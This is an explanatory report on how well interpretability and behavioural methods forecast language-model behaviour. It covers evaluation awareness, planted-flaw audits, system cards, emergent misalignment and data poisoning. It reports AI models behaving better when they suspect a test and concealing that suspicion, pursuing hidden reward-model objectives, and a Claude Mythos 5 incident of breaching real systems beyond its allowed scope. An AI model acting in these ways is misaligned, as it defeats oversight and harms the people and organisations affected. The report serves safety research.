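An analyst may not always have to choose between detecting a concept and steering the model's output. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that, in four models, some directions predict a concept but have little causal effect on the output. Removing these directions made steering 29% more effective at the median and lowered detection accuracy by only 3%, so most of the information needed for detection was also present in directions that influence the output.

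### Follow-ups in larger models

Two more recent lines of work test these ideas on models with billions of parameters, and the results are mixed.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, applied both causal methods to Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b. Each model wrote programs and then judged, in one word, whether they were correct. The methods were trained on programs in one language and tested on another, to see whether they could predict when the model's verdict was right.

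For Qwen3-Coder, the AUROC of an ordinary probe fell from 0.761 to 0.668 when the language changed, while that of value probing fell only from 0.758 to 0.728. Probes on the same number of randomly chosen directions did much worse, so the gain came from the particular directions the causal search had found. For gpt-oss, no method did significantly better than the others.

Predictions were less accurate when the kind of programming task changed. Methods trained on Qwen3-Coder's verdicts about algorithm puzzles did slightly worse than guessing on practical programs that use software libraries, scoring between 0.453 and 0.485. Even where value probing succeeded, it mostly identified problems on which the model's verdicts were unreliable. It was much weaker at telling right verdicts from wrong ones on the same problem, scoring about 0.62.

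Campos and colleagues also found that in some layers of gpt-oss, copying the chosen directions from one program to another produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time. But value probing in those layers scored only 0.52 to 0.58 on new languages, no better than with random directions. This extends the earlier finding about early layers in Llama that locating what controls an answer is not enough to tell whether the answer is right.

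*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a current public competition to predict models' behaviour on mathematical reasoning. Entrants receive an olympiad-level problem and a model that solves it correctly, and must predict whether the model would still succeed if the problem were changed in specified ways. The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing is right 50% of the time. A probe reached 58.4% and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty reached 69.2%. The competition's results workshop is on 11 December 2026.

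In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict how long a reference model would reason about a problem, which they used as a measure of its difficulty. They then predicted that correct answers to easier problems would survive changes. This was right in 28 of 34 labelled cases, with an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 18 for a fixed guess per model and 24 for a method that used only the length of the problem. Pushing one model's activations along the probe's direction did not change how long it reasoned, so they found no evidence that the direction controlled the behaviour it predicted, though they tried only one layer and one strength.

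On a different collection of mathematics problems, the probe could still detect difficulty, but its forecast had an AUROC of 0.35, which means that answers to easier problems were now less likely to survive. This was probably because the problems were changed in different ways. In the competition, most failures came from an added premise that contradicted the rest of the problem. In the other collection, most came from a type of rewrite that the test's designers had applied more often to easy problems.

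The sample has only 34 cases, and the researchers chose the direction of the prediction after looking at them. Whenever two models had labels for the same competition problem, the labels agreed, so the probe's results reflect the problems more than the models. Ishraq and colleagues also warn that the 58.4% reported for the organisers' probe came from its best layer. The average over layers was 50.1%, and choosing the layer on separate data gave 55.2%.

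### What the forecaster has to know already

In both original experiments, the researchers knew what they were looking for. Li and colleagues defined hierarchical heads by the nesting rule, one of two rules they had built into the task. The heads helped distinguish models that nest from models that do not, but they did not reveal the first-symbol rule, which the researchers found by looking at the answers to unfamiliar strings. A model without a hierarchical head might count, use the first symbol or do something else.

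Huang and colleagues likewise needed a hypothesis about how the model solves each task. The multiple-choice questions ranged from algebra to international law, so the only shared mechanism they could use was how the model selects an option. With that mechanism, counterfactual simulation did slightly worse than the model's own confidence on familiar questions. The method also needs prompts with known right answers, and it predicts departures from a correct solution, so it does not cover harmful plans that the model carries out competently.

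Evidence is hard to collect in both cases. Li and colleagues needed hundreds of trained copies, which a frontier developer can't afford, and expect single heads to be less informative in larger networks. Huang and colleagues needed only one model, but they used about two thousand labelled prompts for most tasks and a way to recognise the right answer automatically. Researchers can get both for city names and price ranges, but for a behaviour that has never appeared, they have no examples on which to check either the hypothesis or the forecast.

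Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the wider field. They rated four families of methods (sparse autoencoders, attention analysis, probes, and models built around labelled concepts) on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None met all three standards, and none rated higher than "maybe" for prediction.

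## Interpretability evidence in audits and release decisions

A developer about to release a large language model usually does not know which behaviour to look for and has no known answers to check a forecast against. The last premise of the case against post-hoc forecasting is that dangerous behaviour tends to appear on inputs unlike those examined, and this premise matters most in release decisions. Deployment may bring situations that nobody thought to test. It may also bring situations that match a test except that they are real, and some models can distinguish real use from testing.

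### Models that suspect a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be in a test. This recognition can appear in the model's written reasoning or only in its activations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, examines frontier models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

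Models do not always reveal such suspicions. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank briefing, reports AISI's results for the older Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them 72% of the time and disclosed its awareness in 11% of interactions, so anyone judging awareness from the transcripts would have thought it had fallen.

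A model's awareness that it is being tested matters if it changes the model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) measured how often two Anthropic models cheated on a task designed to tempt them, with and without an added line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7% of runs, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. But if Fable 5.2's rates held more widely, a developer whose tests were all recognisable would predict 70 cases of cheating in 1,000 tasks after release, when the actual number would be 340.

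More realistic tests would help, but it is hard to build a convincing scenario in which a model could do great harm. Developers therefore look inside the model for suspicions and intentions that do not appear in its output. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need the same access, because a model that can deceive and recognise tests could look harmless until it is deployed.

### Audits with a planted flaw

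To test whether tools that examine a model's internals help auditors, researchers plant a flaw in a model and ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. The best-known early audit of this kind is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic. The researchers trained a language model on invented documents about 52 flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One flaw was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the language model to exploit most of these flaws, and it began to exploit the others too, which suggests that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from the reward model.

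Three of the four teams that investigated found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The successful teams used sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and prompts designed to elicit the objective. The result is encouraging, but it can't show how much examining the model's internals helped, because every team with the weights also had the data. Few outside auditors can search a model's training data for documents that describe its flaw.

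*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaced the human teams with an automated investigator and the single model with 56 models. Each was a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers trained half the copies on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour. Many copies then revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to, using a weaker method for some and a stronger one for others.

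The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. Each combination of model and tool was run 16 times.

| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
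| Many varied conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model's answer must begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries from a standard automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use a second language model to write a wide range of prompts, and none of them examines the internals of the model being audited. They rely on the fact that a model trained to hide something in its answers may still reveal it in other kinds of text. The same techniques gave no improvement when Haiku had to write the prompts itself.

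How much the internal tools helped depended on how the model had acquired its flaw. For models that had learned the flaw from documents and had the weaker training against confession, the five internal tools raised the investigator's success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. For models that had learned it from conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. On models with the stronger training against confession, tools that had helped with easier targets often made the investigator perform worse.

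Some tools produced informative output when Sheshadri and colleagues tested them alone, but the investigator, Haiku 4.5, used them too little, failed to distinguish useful evidence from noise, or did not infer the right answer from the evidence. A more capable model might do better.

These success rates limit how much a clean audit can reassure a developer. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has a flaw of this kind. If the audit would catch such a flaw 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, then finding nothing lowers the chance to

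$$\frac{0.1\times0.42}{0.1\times0.42+0.9}\approx 4.5\%$$

With chat alone, it would fall only to 6.7%. Even these figures are optimistic, because every model in *AuditBench* has a flaw and the investigator always makes ten guesses, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted flaw may also be easier to find than one that arises in ordinary training. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested internal tools on strange behaviour that models already showed in response to real users' requests. Its automated procedure, CHIVE, produces explanations of such behaviour and experiments that check them.

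CHIVE samples 30 responses to each of several thousand prompts. A language model reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. An investigating agent then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, samples 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

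In one example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short function, `randomNum(max, min)`, which multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. For the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the inputs `a` and `b` without changing the calculation, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. Gemma had apparently relied on the names rather than the arithmetic.

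The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the frequency of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims with changes in between. The false claims are plausible because the agent had considered each edit worth trying. They also repeated the experiments and discarded the roughly 10% that did not reproduce. After further checks, 1,294 claims about Gemma remained.

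A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the original exchange and estimated the probability that each claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five queries per claim to a tool that reads Gemma's activations. The tool was a sparse autoencoder with a written label for each feature, an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations), or a natural-language autoencoder (which describes an activation in prose).

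None of the tools helped. The table gives the AUROC of three predictors:

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the number of consultations changed, and after Claude Fable 5 worked overnight to improve the prompts and settings for each tool.

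The predictors did use the tools' output, at least sometimes. In one case, Gemma recommended a model called MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. Opus had to estimate the probability that Gemma would change its recommendation if the user added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The natural-language autoencoder's output contained no trace of the distinction between models that can generate text and models that can't. Opus correctly concluded that the reminder would therefore have no effect, and lowered its estimate from 0.50 to 0.25.

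In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc". It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that Gemma was drawing on examples of famous streamers. Opus therefore lowered its estimated probability that changing the default would matter from 0.56 to 0.32, when it should have raised it.

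Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output almost always mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever the causal link between them. The link was explicit in the natural-language autoencoder's output for three of 479 true claims (0.6%). Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Adding these hints to the prediction from the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001, because most of what they revealed was already available to Opus.

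The missing links also biased Opus. When the natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer, the new answer was usually that the edit would have no effect. Opus's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. This is a practical example of a problem also found in linear probes, which can show that information is present without showing whether the model uses it.

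One plausible reason planted flaws are easier to find is that training a model narrowly on one flaw tends to leave a concept in its activations that the prompt doesn't explain. For example, if a model has learned to guard a secret word, an investigator can look for concepts that are active as it begins its answer but absent from the conversation. With the streamer and the badly named inputs, the cause was in the prompt, so there was no such concept to notice. A tendency that arises unintentionally in ordinary training might not leave such an obvious trace either.

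Defenders of these tools often say they are meant to suggest hypotheses, which researchers can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a puzzling behaviour. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five hypotheses. Both models had the right cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. The sample is very small, but in these cases the hypothesis could be reached without access to the internals.

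The study has important limits. Predicting the result of an edit has no practical value in itself, because anyone who can run Gemma can test the edit directly. The study also excluded tools that intervene on the activations, because these come close to running the experiment. Its negative result therefore does not apply to counterfactual simulation, which relied on interventions and was the most successful method for predicting one model's mistakes on altered prompts. The study did not test circuits or weights either. Some edits may be impossible to predict by any method, so it is hard to know how much better than 0.81 a perfect tool could do.

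Karvonen and colleagues add that most of the behaviours they tested were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, while developers use the tools on more sophisticated behaviour that a model may represent more clearly. In a comment under *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, a co-author says he expects tools that examine a model's internals to help most when studying inputs and outputs is very difficult, for instance if a model refrains from harm only because it suspects a test, or gives answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice. He had still thought the tools might help in the CHIVE tests, and he lowered his opinion of them when they didn't.

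His examples are reasonable, but they are cases where nobody can easily tell whether the tool is right. A developer has less reason to trust the tool in these cases if it fails on simple behaviour with known causes.

Training on data from CHIVE improved predictions. Qwen3-8B trained on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and a much larger Qwen model trained on about 40,000. On new claims, both came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus reading the same transcripts. In a separate comparison, a different model trained on the same data predicted Qwen3-8B's behaviour as well as Qwen3-8B did. The improvement therefore seems to come from learning how a model tends to behave rather than from special access to its internal state.

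### What a model represents and what makes it act

Developers already use internal evidence in system cards, the reports they publish about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 covers two versions that share the same weights but have different safeguards. Anthropic searched the model's activations for awareness that it was misbehaving or being tested, in cases where its text did not show that awareness. It also measured grader awareness, the model's attention to how a program or person will score its work, and found that this rose during training and was lower in deployment settings.

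Showing that a model represented a situation as a test does not show that it would have acted differently otherwise, and release decisions usually depend on the second claim. Suppose a model behaves well in all of 100 test runs, and its activations show awareness of the test in 43. Those readings would be the same whether the awareness had no effect on behaviour or was the only reason the model behaved well in those 43 runs. In the first case, the model should behave equally well in deployment. In the second, it would have misbehaved in all 43 runs without that awareness.

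*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) finds that the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. For each transcript in the card's main behavioural audit, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed the evidence and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

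The 43% figure could be compatible with awareness having a large effect on behaviour or no effect. Although the scoring rule requires the judge to decide whether awareness shaped a choice, the judge infers this causal link from readings of the activations, and CHIVE found this kind of inference unreliable.

Interventions give more direct evidence. When Anthropic suppressed an earlier model's internal representations of being in a test, the model, Claude Mythos Preview, became more deceptive, and the increase was larger than in other recent models. In Mythos 5, Anthropic steered the activations against grader awareness, which changed how the model communicated in coding tasks. These experiments address the right question, but like removing a probe's direction, they may also destroy other information, and this damage could explain part of the rise in deception. Suppressing random directions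 of the same size would help rule this out.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that statements about a model's beliefs often imply a prediction. When a system card reports that a model regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate, this is reassuring only if the model would have respected them had it believed otherwise. They want developers to verify such claims by changing the prompt or the activations, although changing only the suspected cause is often difficult. They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the findings with those of someone who only reads the transcript, so it is unclear how much the interpretability tools added.

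### Claude Mythos 5 before and after the incidents

In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 rated the model's overall alignment risk as low. In behavioural tests, Mythos 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 and a little worse than Mythos Preview, but better than all other earlier Claude models. The card warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive as it took them.

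In July, Anthropic disclosed that several Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. It found the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of these systems to enter a real company's database.

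In its September 2026 report on these cases, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic writes that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. It does not regard the behaviour as a new kind of failure, since earlier system cards had described milder recklessness. The internal finding about transgressive actions in the June card had therefore pointed in the right direction, but it did not indicate how far the model would go or in what circumstances.

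Anthropic then built simulated exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and recorded how often each model did something severely harmful. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The rate was 39% for Opus 4.8, described in the June card as roughly comparable, and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. These figures may exaggerate the danger, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models were also correct whenever they concluded that these exercises were simulated.

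The case supports the premise about unfamiliar inputs. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its scope. Once the researchers knew to build this situation, ordinary behavioural tests revealed the tendency in most runs. The pre-release tests had missed it mainly because nobody had thought of the situation, and the internal analyses had not led anyone to it.

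The investigation also shows why a model's apparent belief is a poor basis for prediction. Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic accepted this as the reason for the model's actions, but it withdrew that explanation in September. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

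To test whether the model's stated belief affected its actions, the researchers restarted the run from selected points with altered evidence. In runs from one of these points, the model wrote that its target might be real about 11% of the time, and 88% of the time when given stronger signs that the situation was real. But it acted outside its sandbox about 45% of the time with or without the stronger signs. Only an explicit statement that it was connected to the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

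In another of the incidents, an internal research model backed down in every run when researchers inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real, and in no run when the statement said they were simulated. Both this model and Mythos 5 had written that they were in a simulation, but changing that stated belief had much less effect on Mythos 5. Experiments revealed this difference, which reading the belief alone would not have shown.

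Anthropic also examined the activations of Mythos 5 after the incident. At 44 of the 234 steps where the model described its surroundings as simulated, a natural-language autoencoder gave some indication that they were real. The company calls its internal results inconclusive on their own and "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The tool also described the model as "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic is cautious about this finding because the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the description may only repeat the visible text.

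According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing of Mythos 5, in which the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI's *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model frequently attacked in simulated versions of the test, even where it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Evaluation awareness can make a dangerous model look safe, but developers can also use it as an excuse to ignore a real warning. The investigators advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour in a test merely because the model had reasoned that the situation was simulated.

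Monitors would probably have done better than the forecast. Anthropic found that the cybersecurity classifiers it uses with Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It had switched them off, as is usual when testing a model's cyber abilities. But a monitor that reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the targets as simulated.

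### How much to expect from looking inside

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers have no principled way to rule out tendencies to deceive or seek power, because they do not design a model's internal mechanisms. He added that a deceptive model would try to hide such tendencies from behavioural tests. He hoped for something like a brain scan that could find most problems in a model, and said Anthropic aimed to do this reliably by 2027. He cited the audit with the hidden objective as an early sign of progress, because some teams had made good use of interpretability tools.

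Neel Nanda, who leads a mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current methods lose information and make errors, and that failing to find deception does not prove it is absent. He did not consider behavioural tests reliable either. He proposed using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, since a model would then have to get past all of them.

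How much an interpretability tool adds to behavioural tests depends on whether it catches flaws they miss. Suppose the tests miss 30% of dangerous flaws and the tool misses 60%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 18% of flaws. If the tool finds only what a careful reader would have noticed in the transcripts, the two together still miss 30%. In CHIVE, the tools seemed close to this second case. They may add more when they detect evaluation awareness, because models often don't mention it in their text.

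Nanda's team announced in late 2025 that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely, towards methods that are useful on tasks with measurable results. Nanda still works on reading activations, and he co-authored *Building better activation oracles* in 2026.

Amodei's target year begins in a few weeks, and recent reports from his company, Anthropic, suggest that the goal is still distant. In its September investigation, Anthropic trusted the models' written reasoning and answers to questions more than its internal tools, even though it had found Mythos 5's reasoning to be biased. It also cited the difficulty of assessing models before release as one reason for supporting slower frontier development.

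The evidence so far fits Nanda's expectations better, but it does not rule out the check that Amodei hopes for. Tools that intervene on a model or analyse its weights may succeed where reading activations has failed. For now, Karvonen and colleagues recommend treating causal claims based on activation readings as only suggestive.

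## Forecasting behaviour from training data, early signals and sampling

In the CHIVE experiments, reading a finished model's activations added nothing to reading its transcripts. But developers can also forecast behaviour without explaining the finished model, by examining the data before training, tracking a few directions in the model's activations, or running the model many times and extrapolating from the results. Much of this work began with a surprising effect of fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset.

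### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, for example that AIs should enslave humans, which the researchers call emergent misalignment. About 20% of its answers to a selected set of questions were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

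The same code did not have this effect when the users in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the intent implied by the answers matters, as well as their content. The format of the test also matters, since asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed unaffected.

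As in the parentheses task, more than one rule fits the training data. Both "write insecure code" and "harm the user" fit all 6,000 examples. Fine-tuning seems to favour the broader rule quite strongly. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, trained a model on risky financial advice while varying how the step size changed during training. They looked for a run that fitted the advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such improvement was about 4 points on a 100-point scale.

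### Reading the data before training

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, try to predict such effects before fine-tuning. Each forecasting question specifies a model, a dataset and a failure mode, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the model on the dataset will make the failure clearly more common.

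Their benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, contains more than 5,000 of these questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten datasets each demonstrate one failure in one field, such as financial advice that hides its uncertainty. Six contain only sound answers on subjects such as astronomy. The other 16 come from two real collections of training conversations, and in ten of these 16 the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the examples with bad ones.

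To find out which failures emerged, the researchers fine-tuned the models. Before and after fine-tuning, they asked each model 200 multiple-choice questions per failure mode, 20 times each, and measured how often it chose the one misaligned option. They counted a failure as having emerged if the increase was statistically significant and larger than the drift that harmless fine-tuning causes in the same model. This happened in about 22% of the 426 test cases, which paired the five most capable models with datasets that the forecaster had not seen.

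Their best forecaster starts with a language model that samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on anything that might corrupt a model. A second language model reads the report and scores how coherently the data pushes towards each failure mode. A logistic regression then combines four numbers:

- $\alpha$, how often this failure emerged in earlier fine-tuning runs
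- $\gamma$, the dataset's score for this failure
- $B$, the dataset's highest score for any failure
- $b$, how often the target model already chooses the misaligned option.

With each number measured in standard deviations from its average, the forecast is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}},\qquad s=-1.97+0.96\,\alpha+2.40\,B-0.50\,\gamma-0.19\,b$$

If all four predictors are average, the probability is 12%. It rises to 48% if $B$ and $\gamma$ are each one standard deviation higher, and to 71% if the failure is also one that emerges unusually often. $B$ and $\gamma$ are nearly equal in practice, and leaving $\gamma$ out makes the forecasts no worse, so the negative weight on $\gamma$ doesn't mean that pushing towards a failure makes it less likely.

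| Forecaster | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The target model, predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 |
| Frontier models shown 100 examples from the dataset | 0.48–0.65 |
| An open model fine-tuned on the forecasting task | 0.682 |
| The failure's past rate, $\alpha$, alone | 0.713 |
| Frontier models also told how weaker models turned out on the same data | 0.72–0.76 |
| $\alpha$ and $b$, without reading the data | 0.736 |
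| GPT-5.6 Sol, given all four numbers | 0.785 |
| Logistic regression on all four numbers | 0.801 |

The failure's past rate does better than any frontier model that only reads examples, but it can't help choose between datasets because it is the same for all of them. When the failure mode is fixed, $\alpha$ alone scores exactly 0.5, while the full forecaster scores 0.79. When the dataset is fixed, reading the data adds nothing to the forecast, and only $b$ depends on the target model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their system mostly estimates how hazardous a dataset is, with a weak correction for the model.

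The forecaster was right 69.7% of the time on a version of the test in which half the failures emerged. If it is equally accurate for failures that emerge and those that don't, only about 39% of its warnings would be correct at the true rate of 22%. That may be good enough for deciding which datasets to inspect, but not for rejecting data automatically.

The benchmark also measures choices between written options, which may not match behaviour in open conversation. Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a real training dataset. All four models trained on the filtered data chose fewer misaligned options than models trained on the full data. But for GPT-4.1, removing the same number of examples at random worked better. In long simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the filtered data had no clear advantage over the full data. All the experiments used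 supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples, whereas developers train frontier models on far more data and also use reinforcement learning.

Some harmful training data may look harmless to a reader. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a GPT-4.1 model that became misaligned after training on the insecure code. The researchers had it generate number sequences, removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666, and trained another model on the rest. That model could also become misaligned, even though an auditor reading the dataset would have seen only ordinary numbers.

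### Persona features

A model's activations might reveal an effect of training data that the text of the data does not. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for such an effect with a sparse autoencoder trained on GPT-4o's activations. They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after harmful fine-tuning and ranked the autoencoder's 2.1 million features by how much their average strength had increased. They then tested the top 1,000 by steering the original and fine-tuned models with each one. They kept the features that made the original model misbehave when added and made the fine-tuned models behave better when subtracted.

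The most powerful of the ten remaining features was the "toxic persona" feature, which in ordinary text responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. The increase in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main experiments, and the most relevant features could do so even when measured on a single prompt.

Here, a measurement on a single prompt indicates how a model behaves across many unrelated subjects, which is a counterexample to the idea that local measurements never reveal anything global. It works because harmful fine-tuning on very different subjects strengthens the same direction, which the researchers learned by comparing many finished models. Wang and colleagues suggest that the original training text taught the model a range of characters, and that strengthening a malicious one is an easy way to fit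 narrowly bad examples. The measurement indicates behaviour across subjects only as long as harmful fine-tuning continues to strengthen that same direction.

They also report that the feature can give an early warning. It rose substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although behavioural tests found no misalignment at that level. Misalignment appeared in those tests at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. However, each mixture was used to train a different model, so the warning comes at a lower share of bad data, not at an earlier time. The 5% models did not go on to become misaligned. Their raised readings could be early warnings or false alarms, depending on whether those models have a fault that the tests missed.

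A model trained to cheat on coding tasks gives better evidence of a hidden fault. The model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was also more active in it. Other tests showed that the model had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

Wang and colleagues describe their audit as relatively easy because they already knew which behaviour to look for and could produce it reliably. They also tried ranking features by their increase on the fine-tuning data alone, without the misalignment test. The toxic persona feature and three sarcastic ones were still in the top 100, but an auditor would have to recognise that they were the important ones. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) makes this easier by cancelling out changes that come only from the subject of the data. The selection among the remaining features is still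 manual and favours descriptions such as "harmful" or "deceptive". The features behind a new kind of failure might not have alarming descriptions.

### Persona vectors

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure can extract a persona vector from just a plain-language description of a trait. The method, from a 2025 paper by Runjin Chen and co-authors, needs no autoencoder. It collects activations from answers that show the trait and answers that do not. The persona vector $v$ is the difference between the two groups' average activations, as in a difference-of-means probe. Developers can use it to steer or monitor a model.

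To score training data, a developer can project each answer onto the vector. If $h$ is the model's average activation over the answer, the projection is

$$\frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

For $v=(3,4)$, which has length 5, a training answer with $h=(4,2)$ has a projection of (12 + 8)/5 = 4. The model's own answer to the same question is a useful baseline, because training on text the model would have written anyway should change the model little. If that answer has $h=(1,0.5)$, its projection is (3 + 2)/5 = 1, so the training answer lies 3 units further towards the trait. A large average difference over the dataset suggests that fine-tuning on it would strengthen the trait.

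This calculation takes little compute and needs no fine-tuning, but the vector can also pick up other differences between the two groups of answers. If every sycophantic answer is also long and enthusiastic, the vector will include length and enthusiasm, just as the deception probe in the earlier example included role-play. The developer must also describe a trait before looking for it.

### Predicting scores from earlier activations

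Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict which questions a model would answer harmfully after fine-tuning, using only activations from before it. They ran the earlier model on each test question, without an answer, and recorded its activation $a_i$. They measured this along 150 random directions $d_j$ and squared the results:

$$z_{ij}=(a_i\cdot d_j)^2$$

They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many weights to zero. It predicted the fine-tuned model's average harmlessness score, from 0 to 100, on question $i$. The regression is linear in the squared measurements but not in the activations.

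The predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variation in scores between questions. Compared with always guessing the average, they reduced the root-mean-square error from 24.1 points to 16.4 in the best case and from 24.0 to 20.8 in the worst. The activations therefore contain information about where the damage from fine-tuning will appear, although even the best-case error is large.

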